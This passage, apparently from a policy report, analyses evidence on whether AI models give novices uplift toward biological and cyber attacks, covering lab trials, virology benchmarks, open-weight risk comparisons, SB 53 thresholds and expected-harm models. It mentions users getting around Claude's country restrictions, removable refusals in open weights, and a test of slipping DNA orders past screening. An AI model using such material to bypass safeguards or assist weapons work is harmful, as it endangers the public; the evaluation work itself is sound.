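Because so few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range, given the data and the model's assumptions. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes better use of the data than comparing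 four successes with five.

### How much the trial could have detected

Active Site concedes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, its summary for general readers, that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, 7.8% to 6.6%.

Suppose the models really had doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

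7.85 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ (0.132 − 0.066)² ≈ 320

The figure 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. The terms in the first bracket measure how much each group's result varies by chance, and the divisor is the square of the difference between the two rates. The trial would therefore have needed about 640 people, but it had 153. The table shows what a true doubling would look like on average at each trial size.

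| | 76 per group | 320 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes, internet only | 5 | 21 |
| Expected successes with models | 10 | 42 |
| Expected gap | 5 | 21 |
| Gap needed for significance | About 7 | About 15 |

With 76 people per group, a model that doubled the success rate would usually produce a difference too small to be statistically significant. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

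The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core workflow, and 75 people per group is enough to detect a gap that large. Biology experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted 12% and 27%. Almost everyone overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without AI.

The trial is good evidence against the absolute uplift of 15 percentage points that the forecasters predicted. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +6. But their prediction also implied a ratio of 2.25, which the trial does not exclude, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Whether the forecast appears wrong therefore depends on which measure is reported.

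### "No significant difference" in a legal rule

A law might impose a duty on the developer of any model that at least doubles novices' success in the laboratory. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 contains 2, so the trial's nine successes don't establish whether the models of mid-2025 meet that threshold. The duty would therefore not apply if the regulator had to prove that a model meets the threshold, but it would apply if the developer had to prove that its model does not. The burden of proof would also decide the outcome under a threshold of five extra percentage points. A developer could meet its burden under a more lenient rule, such as the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, because 5 is well above the interval.

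The civil standard of "more likely than not" differs from statistical significance. A plaintiff could cite the 85.5% probability that the models gave some help with a typical task, and argue that uplift was more likely than not despite a p-value of 0.759. The defendant would reply that the researchers devised that analysis after the fact, and that it supports only a small effect. The second objection is strong, because the credible interval implies a probability of roughly one in eight that the models doubled success at a typical task. On this evidence, a court could reasonably find that the models gave some uplift, but not that they doubled success.

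A statute could deal with much of this by stating the smallest effect that matters and accepting a null result only when the confidence interval excludes an effect that large.

### Whether novices were the right people to test

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they may gain more from it than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, makes this argument about users with basic university-level training in biology. Past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a US Army biodefence researcher. Critics add that a model will probably be able to help an expert past a last obstacle before it can guide a beginner through the whole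 job, in which case a threshold based on novices would give a late warning.

The usual reply is that novices who want to do harm far outnumber experts who do. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would on average include 0.2, a ratio of 1,500 to one. Experts would still be the greater danger if an expert with a model were more than 1,500 times as likely to build a working weapon as a novice with one. That is quite possible for a weapon that novices almost never manage to make.

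Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience changed how much the models helped people grow cells, but all their participants had so little experience that this was a weak test and can't settle the question. The participants roughly match the "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, though they are slightly more junior. The result is therefore relevant to those thresholds but provides little evidence about the ones for expert teams.

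Measuring experts in a laboratory is harder. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's authors, calls for researchers to start piloting such studies now. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight because it is more dangerous. Experts also vary far more than novices, so two small groups could differ by chance even if neither used a model. One remedy is to give each expert two matched tasks, one with the model and one without, in random order, and compare that expert's two results. This works only if the tasks are equally hard.

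### How well the participants used the models

Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the quickest way to explain what went wrong in an experiment. Some hardly used the models at all. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to watch than to read about. The participants had four hours of training, whereas a determined attacker might spend months learning to use a chatbot well. Hong and colleagues accept that their result does not estimate the worst case.

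The evidence on whether heavier use of a model helps is mixed. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. In its own laboratory studies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025). But AISI gave no success rates or control group results, so its studies do not show uplift. Neither finding about heavy use shows cause and effect. Persistent people may ask more questions and also succeed more often, while struggling people may ask more questions and still fail.

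In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which used the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to give a better explanation of what went wrong. It looked at the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Before doing any physical work, participants had to choose which of the supplied materials to combine, a problem they could solve entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the others had failed at the physical work.

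The original count of 56 people was too high, because many of them had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people reached the hands-on stage with a choice and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, almost double the 21% from the original count. The models had often given bad advice on the part of the task where they should have been most useful.

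The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. It still allows a rough estimate of what better advice could do. Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials. If a better model had led all 60 to a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people (32% of the group) would have finished the task, compared with 18% of the control group.

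The trial may also have made the work easier than a real attempt would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. These advantages raise both groups' success rates but do not clearly raise or lower the uplift. The limits on the control group are more likely to matter. Its members could read online forums but not post on them, and they could not email anyone for advice. A real attacker without AI could do both, at some risk of attracting attention. Letting the control group do the same would probably reduce any measured uplift.

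### Trials take longer than releases

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the results mainly describe models from the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* was comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol at interpreting raw experimental data. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

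A faster trial would help only a little. According to Righetti, a company typically has between a few days and a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run such a study rather than a lack of money, since the LAB-Bench question set cost even more, about $2.9 million by his estimate. He also thinks later trials could be quicker now that somebody has done one.

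Righetti proposes large trials about every six months, whose results would help researchers judge the quicker automated tests that companies run on each new model. The Los Alamos researchers similarly suggest a few large studies to find where uplift happens, followed by automated tests of those points. As Righetti acknowledges, his plan assumes that a company can correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a model on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards the same week. It can't do this with an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

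The delay matters less for a finding of substantial uplift than for a finding of none, because if one model gives substantial uplift, its successors probably will too. A finding of no uplift applies only to the models in the trial and to weaker ones, so a regulator could not justifiably use Active Site's result to clear a model released in late 2026. Righetti concludes that companies should build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

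### Computer tasks and laboratory work

The gains on computer tasks look much larger. Zhang and colleagues found that models raised novices' odds of a correct answer about fourfold, and AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for a virology experiment, compared with people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Both figures are odds ratios, which makes the gap with Active Site's ratio of success rates look bigger than it is, but the difference in calculation explains only part of that gap.

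Part of the remaining difference comes from the tasks. A person who copies a correct answer from a chatbot gets full marks on a written question, but in the laboratory they still have to carry out the work, and one mistake can cancel the answer's benefit. The main measure in Active Site's trial also required success at three different tasks, so the extra people who grew cells did not raise the result if they then failed to assemble the DNA.

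A model's measured effect also depends on how much time participants have. On a written test the control group may have an hour or two to find an answer, whereas Active Site's control group had eight weeks to search, fail and try again. A model that mostly saves time will show a larger effect when the deadline is short. The Los Alamos results fit this pattern, since the control group had nearly caught up by the second attempt, though with ten people that could easily be chance. Such a model would help a hurried attacker more than a patient one.

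Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar difference among professional scientists. It cites a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. These scientists already have the practical skills, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

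The gap could narrow as models improve. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial showed that many participants had failed before their practical skills were tested, because the models had given them wrong answers to an on-screen problem. Newer models already get some of those answers right. Some commentators took the original result as confirmation that text cannot replace practice, but how much of the remaining difficulty is a matter of practice will be unclear until somebody repeats the trial with current models, as Active Site says it intends to do.

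## Benchmark scores and comparisons with other AI models

Developers release models much faster than anyone can run a laboratory trial, so much of the evidence published with a new model comes from benchmarks that a computer can score. Developers compare the model's score with those of human experts or other AI models. No novices take part, with or without internet search.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

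The best-known of these benchmarks is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which included an image. Many of the methods could serve both medicine and weapons, but SecureBio left out some material it considered too hazardous.

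SecureBio then gave virologists questions from their own declared specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. The strict scoring partly explains this low figure. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right only 26% of the time. At 90% per statement, the figure is 53%, so a modest advantage on single statements can double the score.

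| Who took the test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own specialties | Original | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | Original | 43.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Original | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Anthropic's updated set-up | 58% |
| Virologists | Second version, text-only questions | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | Second version, text-only questions | 56.4% |

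SecureBio examined GPT-5.5 before its release and reported that it outscored every virologist who had taken the test. Differences of a few points between models mean little, partly because the versions of the test differ. When Anthropic changed how it ran the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

### Why beating experts does not establish uplift

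The VCT compares an AI model working alone with virologists working alone. It doesn't test novices trying to make a weapon, who are the people in the threat model, so it doesn't measure what they can achieve with or without the AI model.

SecureBio's choice of questions gives some evidence about the missing baseline, since a novice with a search engine should do badly on questions that survived the web-search filter. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet scored far below experts on such questions, and access to models raised the novices' scores a great deal. But the trial measured this uplift by testing people. It could not have been inferred from the models' own scores, because novices often made the models' answers worse.

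Benchmark questions also leave out part of the work a real user would have to do, because a virologist has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and written them down. SecureBio accepts that asking such a question takes some expertise, but argues that beginners can use tutorials, manuals and chatbots to reach the point where they need expert help. That may be right, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

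Laboratory evidence is a reason for caution in treating benchmark scores as a measure of uplift. In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists tested on questions matched to their specialties. In Active Site's laboratory trial that summer, novices with access to leading models completed the core workflow no more often than novices without it. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate, but it showed that models that scored at expert level on written questions did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers.

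The correct answers represent a consensus among several virologists, and SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contains the views of the whole field. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask colleagues too, so the experts' 22.1% score probably understates what a real laboratory can manage without AI. This matters for thresholds about expert teams.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, points out that benchmarks have an advantage over other biological risk tests because readers can usually examine sample questions and see what a score refers to. A low score can also help show that a model hasn't reached a risk threshold, but this use has nearly disappeared. Anthropic still counts a score on the Virology Capabilities Test as "notable" if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%, but the first model to beat the median virologist came out in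 February 2024.

A model can also score low because it refuses to answer. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in a related test on dangerous human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. A low raw score can therefore understate how much a model could help an attacker who gets around its safeguards.

Anthropic has also run a test with human participants that used experts as the standard of comparison. In an exercise it reported in September 2026, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. This suggests that the model made up for some missing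 expertise, though there were only five teams and all of them had the model. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but testing that counterfactual would have required a group without the model.

### Beam and twelve other open models

The US company Reflection AI released the weights of its first open model, Beam, on October 16, 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared Beam's biological abilities with those of 12 other open-weight models, eight of them Chinese. Reflection called this a marginal-risk approach, meaning that the release should not add risk "beyond what is already in the ecosystem".

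| Test | Beam | Rank of 13 | Highest score | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text-only questions | 52% | Joint 3rd | 56.4% | 21.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 1st | 61% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% | 33% |
| World-Class Biology (rare expert knowledge) | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% | 14% |
| Designing DNA fragments on a computer | 82.1% | 11th | 100% | None given |

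These results support the claim that Beam is an ordinary member of the group. Beam placed first on the pathogen test, which covers the organisms of greatest concern, but it led GLM-5.2 by only 0.3 points, and the sampling error on each score is about five points with 100 questions. All 13 models beat the expert reference on this test, so an ordinary model in this group still scores at expert level.

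Rankings also depend on how many attempts a model gets. On a test of getting DNA orders past screening software, Beam ranked eleventh by average score and fifth by the best of three attempts. An attacker can try more than once but would have to recognise which attempt was best.

For chemical weapons, Reflection used 408 multiple-choice questions, on which Beam scored 62.4% and the 13 models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. Reflection concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge was comparable to that of other open models and "remains at the level of general, publicly available science". The scores support the comparison with other models but are weak evidence for the claim about public science. The test's designers left out information too sensitive to publish, so knowing it would not raise a model's score.

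### What twenty people can support

Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten could use only Beam and ten could use only Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. There was no group without AI. An expert then marked the plans against a list of 14 requirements.

The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Both medians were zero because eight people with Kimi and nine with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi group's average would have been about 1.1.

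Reflection described the result as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, while stating that it was not statistically significant. Even this claim overstates the evidence. Only three of the 20 people scored any points, two with Kimi and one with Beam, which is the most even split possible among three people. If the true scoring rates were 20% with one model and 10% with the other, a trial would need roughly 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

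Refusals may explain some of the gap. In a separate test, Beam declined about 65% of high-risk biology requests, whereas Kimi K3 declined no more than 36%. If Beam also refused requests during the trial, the low scores of the group using it are partly due to a safeguard that someone with the weights could remove with further training.

Reflection then concluded more broadly that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't establish this, because it had no baseline. If people with only a search engine would all have scored zero, the person who scored 56 with Kimi could be an example of the uplift the study was meant to detect. But that person might also have done just as well without Kimi.

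The trial rules out a very large effect. If Beam enabled half of such novices to write a good plan in five hours, the chance that all ten participants would fail is less than one in a thousand. But if it enabled one in five, all ten would fail about one time in nine. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect on a fifth of novices, which would be an enormous risk. Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

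Based on this evidence, the company rated Beam's biological and chemical risk "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". This is a reasonable finding about how Beam compares with its rivals, but "Limited" sounds like a statement about how dangerous the model is. If all 13 models gave novices substantial help, each could still receive the same rating.

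### Similar reasoning at other companies

Thinking Machines, another US developer, asked much the same question about its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that neither was the most capable model available, so it mainly considered whether releasing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its own tests and those of four outside organizations found no material added risk.

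Two parts of Thinking Machines' assessment are stronger than a comparison of scores. Because anyone can remove an open model's refusals, the company trained versions of its models to comply with harmful requests, and found that these versions were still comparable to existing open models. It also said that finding no advance in dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", and considered whether its models made existing capabilities easier to use. But when the company reports no "new uplift", it too means uplift over other AI models.

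OpenAI lets rivals' models affect its safeguards. Its voluntary framework has a clause for the case where another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and weaker protections. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it has rigorously confirmed the release and meets three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- the company acknowledges the change publicly;
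- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that, under this clause, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover that case, but it allows OpenAI only to weaken its safeguards, not remove them. It also doesn't change the definition of a dangerous model. OpenAI still measures its threshold for novices against the tools available in 2021, and it considers rivals only when deciding how much protection is worthwhile. This is better than including rivals' models in the baseline, because OpenAI would still have to admit that its model was dangerous.

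The third condition gives little protection when the rival's model has open weights. Someone can remove all of that model's safeguards, so almost any safeguard at OpenAI would be "more protective". Protection then depends almost entirely on the first condition, which relies on OpenAI's own judgement of what counts as a meaningful increase.

### The conflict with SB 53

The exclusion for public information in California's SB 53 covers only information available from sources other than foundation models. A comparison with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 therefore can't show that the exclusion applies. Suppose 2% of novices succeed at some task with search alone, 8% with the best open model already released, and 8% with a new model. The new model is no improvement on the old one, but its users succeed four times as often as people using search alone. If the information behind the extra successes isn't in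 any textbook, journal or website, SB 53 still counts the risk, even if other models supply the same information.

Beam may fall outside SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 training operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token (a small piece of text). Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was initially trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Later training would have had to use about 29 times that amount to reach the threshold. Reflection was therefore probably free to choose its own question, but a larger developer that submitted the same kind of assessment under SB 53 would not have answered the question in the statute.

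OpenAI's legal framework is closer to the statute. For CBRN risks, it compares its lowest tier with publicly available information or search engines and its middle tier with the tools of 2021. The proposed FRONTIER Act might be more compatible with Reflection's method, because its main clause doesn't exclude other AI models as a public source.

### How small steps accumulate

A baseline made of other AI models rises with every stronger release. Suppose a rule restricts any model that raises novices' success rate to at least 1.5 times what the best existing model allows. If ten models come out in turn, each raising the rate by 10% over the last, the rule restricts none of them, even though together they multiply the starting rate by 1.1^10, or about 2.6.

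| Release | Success rate | Ratio to the previous model | Ratio to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | | 1.00 |
| First | 2.2% | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Fourth | 2.9% | 1.1 | 1.46 |
| Fifth | 3.2% | 1.1 | 1.61 |
| Tenth | 5.2% | 1.1 | 2.59 |

The fifth release would cross the threshold if the baseline were fixed, but with a moving baseline, no release ever has to. Developers could make much larger increases and still comply. Ten increases of 49% would multiply the starting rate by about 54, if that rate were low enough to allow it.

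Trials wouldn't detect the small steps either. To have an 80% chance of finding a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, a trial would need about 80,000 people in each group. Every developer in the series could honestly report that it had found no significant difference from the previous model.

The arithmetic assumes that each release is better than everything before it, but many are not. A model that is worse than the best one available in every respect adds nothing to the total, and Beam's middling scores suggest that it added little. But the baseline is certainly changing. Thinking Machines cleared Inkling by comparing it with existing open models. Inkling was then one of the 12 models in Reflection's comparison, and Beam can now serve as a baseline for another developer. Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Meta released Muse Spark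 Open, which it calls the most capable US open-weight model, a day before Beam. Reflection's comparison did not include Muse Spark Open.

Open models have also caught up with closed models from a few months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the molecular biology test in April 2026, and Reflection later reported scores of about 59% for two open models. The test set-ups may have differed, but the trend is clear enough.

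A simple remedy is to compare each new model with both the best available model and a fixed baseline, such as search without AI. The first comparison estimates what a single release adds, and the second tracks the total uplift across releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, proposes basing each release on demonstrated safety and the risk in its context, instead of on precedent. That would at least stop developers from justifying a release solely by pointing to the previous one.

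### If an equal model is already available

Developers of open models can reply that if anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding one more will stop very few attackers while depriving researchers and businesses of its benefits. This is correct for a model that really is equal in every respect. A regulator who had blocked Beam while leaving Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 online would have struggled to name an attack that the decision prevented.

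But equal scores don't make two models equally useful to an attacker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that running and altering the largest open models takes considerable computing power and skill, so for now the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. A model that does the same work more cheaply could extend the risk to people with less money. Beam's main selling point is its low cost. Reflection says Beam needs a third to a quarter of the computation of many similar models, but none of Beam's biology scores measure how this affects who could misuse it.

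Two models with the same average score may also fail on different questions, and the score does not measure how much their mistakes overlap. If each model answered half of a set correctly and their errors were independent, at least one would be right on 75% of the set. A user with both could benefit if they could tell which answer was correct.

A benchmark on which every model beats the experts is weak evidence that the models are equally capable. GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have similar VCT scores, though on different versions of the test. If they were equally useful to an attacker, Anthropic would achieve little by restricting virology on its public models. In August 2026 its Fable 5 model still passed virology requests to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic justified its safeguards by saying that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A troubleshooting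 test like the VCT may not measure performance on those tasks, so judging whether the safeguards are worth the burden on biologists requires other evidence about them.

If an equal model will appear in three months, withholding this one gains three months, which might be enough to finish a software patch but not to build a vaccine factory. A developer also can't justify releasing the first model at a new level of danger by pointing to an equal one, because none exists yet. Since nobody can recall published weights, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models be more conservative than developers of closed ones when setting the capability levels that trigger precautions. A mistaken first release of an open model would be permanent, and every later developer could cite it as the baseline.

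## Risk models and reports of actual misuse

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it define catastrophic risk in deaths, injuries and dollars, but trials produce success rates and benchmarks produce scores. To get from one to the other, somebody has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack and how much harm each success would do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a way of doing this. They wanted a minimum threshold that all developers could share, and for misuse they chose expected harm as the unit:

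expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

AI's share is this figure with the model minus the same figure without it, added up over every kind of attack.

An uplift trial estimates only how a model changes an attempt's chance of success. Suppose ten groups a year attempt some attack, 0.05% of attempts succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.0005 × 1,000 = 5 a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 0.2%, expected deaths rise to 20, 15 of them due to the model. But the model might also lead more people to attempt the attack by convincing them that it is feasible. If attempts double too, expected deaths rise to 40, 35 of them due to the model. If attempts double while the chance of success stays at 0.05%, the model adds five expected deaths a year, although even a perfect trial would find no uplift. Trials can't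 measure a model's effect on the number of attempts, because researchers recruit the participants and tell them what to attempt.

In this example, five expected deaths a year means an attack that kills 1,000 people roughly once in 200 years. If the model raises the chance of success to 0.2%, that becomes once in 50 years. SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies to a single incident, so any such attack would meet it, even though the yearly average does not. The legal argument would be about whether a 2% chance per year is a "material" risk, and the statute gives no number for "material".

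### Stages and routes

An attacker has to get through several stages, so Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of passing each stage. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20% | 80% |
| Obtaining materials | 50% | 50% |
| Production | 5% | 5% |
| Release | 10% | 10% |
| All four | 0.05% | 0.2% |

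The model helps only with planning, yet the overall chance of success quadruples. The gain is still just 0.15 percentage points, because nearly everyone fails at production or release. Raising the success rate for production from 5% to 20% would have had the same effect. Planning now succeeds 80% of the time, so even perfect advice could raise that rate by only another quarter, while the rate for production could still rise twentyfold.

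Anterola and colleagues argue that large gains at the stages that depend on information may matter little while the physical stages remain difficult. This is true of the number of extra attacks, which stays small. They also write that such gains would leave the chance of success unchanged, but by their own formula this holds only if attackers already pass the informational stages nearly every time. Otherwise the ratio reflects the whole gain, as in the table.

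The multiplication is exact only if each figure is the chance that people who have passed all the earlier stages will pass the next one. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two laboratory stages 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10% of the time. The average pass rate for each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But 41% get through both stages, because most of those who pass the first are skilled. Researchers who tested each stage on a new group of people and multiplied the results would underestimate the danger.

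Attackers may also have several ways to complete a stage. If there are three routes to release, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That alone would raise the overall chance without AI from 0.05% to about 0.14%. This calculation assumes that the attacker can try all three routes and that they fail independently, which is doubtful if all three require the same missing skill. Anterola and colleagues think that obtaining a pathogen and releasing it can each be done in several ways. A chatbot could therefore provide uplift just by suggesting a route the attacker had not considered, and a trial that gave every participant the same procedure would not detect that uplift.

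### Why cyber harm gets a number

Anterola and colleagues could put numbers into the formula for cyberattacks because there is a long record of cybercrime. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To measure what models can do, they use a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. No model from before 2026 had completed it, but GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year.

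They make clear that this figure is closer to a worked example than to a forecast. They themselves chose how the $500 billion divides among ten kinds of attack and how much AI would add to each. They also left out the help AI gives to defenders. About 73% of the extra harm comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, where they think defenders already use AI heavily. If better defences cancelled all of that, about $18 billion would remain.

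Even the lower figure is far above SB 53's $1 billion, but the two aren't comparable because Anterola and colleagues' figure is a yearly total and the statute's applies to one incident. They say they use the statute's figure only for scale. A million frauds of $1,000 each total $1 billion without any catastrophe. Conversely, a 1% yearly chance of a single $50 billion attack has an expected cost of only $500 million a year, but the statute is about that kind of event. SB 53 also covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, which excludes a criminal who uses a chatbot to write better phishing emails.

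The model can also account for how a developer releases its product. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. To bring $68 billion down to $1 billion, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level. Nobody has measured whether identity checks and monitoring reduce exposure that much.

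The proposed cyber threshold tests a model's raw capability and doesn't depend on the dollar figures or on any comparison between people with and without a model. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the simulated attack, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent a decision based on one lucky run. But with the specified method, a single success is enough to put it above zero. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs.

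### The missing baseline for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, but don't estimate the harm. They regard the number of sophisticated attacks in modern times as effectively zero. Analysts therefore can't observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. This leaves them no data to check a model's predictions against, whereas analysts in cybersecurity eventually get data that contradict a bad estimate.

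A fuller history of failed plots would be of limited help in measuring uplift. Suppose historians identified 20 serious attempts, all of which failed. The chance of seeing 20 failures would be 99% if each attempt had a 0.05% chance of success, and 96% if each had a 0.2% chance. Because the record would fit both rates almost equally well, it could not reveal a fourfold uplift even if half of the plotters had used a chatbot.

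Expert judgement is the main substitute. Specialists estimate the chance of passing each stage, with and without AI, and give a range for each estimate. A computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times to show how widely the overall result varies. The method reveals disagreement among the experts but can't establish that they are right. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, their errors are too. If experts estimate each of six probabilities at twice its true value, their overall figure will be 64 times too high. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, two panels differed more than sevenfold on the same biological plans.

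If an error multiplies the estimates with and without the model by the same factor, it cancels out of their ratio. Experts might therefore be right that a model doubles the chance of success even if their estimates of that chance are far off. Their judgment would be enough to apply a rule written as a ratio, but not to estimate expected deaths, which also requires the baseline chance of success.

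For biology, Anterola and colleagues can only describe what a future threshold would look like. It would apply when the simulated ratio exceeded a set level, such as 2, at the 90th percentile. Taken literally, this is a cautious rule, because a developer would have to act if one simulation in ten put the ratio above 2. The uplift would also have to be concentrated in obtaining, preparing or releasing the agent. Most existing tests measure earlier, more informational stages, and none of those they reviewed specifically measures release, so the evidence needed to apply the rule mostly doesn't exist. They add that their threshold is designed for attacks that kill far more than 50 people, so it could miss some that SB 53 covers.

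### Five biology cases from Anthropic

Developers can also study how people use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. As far as the company knows, no private firm had published such evidence before. The researchers are working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. In all five cases, users got around controls meant to keep Claude out of certain countries.

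| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Edited research documents and wrote code for the platform that gave scientists access | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and editing for several weeks | Confined the researcher to two of the weakest models |
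| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to optimise the toxins | Helped to build both | Mostly did not intervene |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

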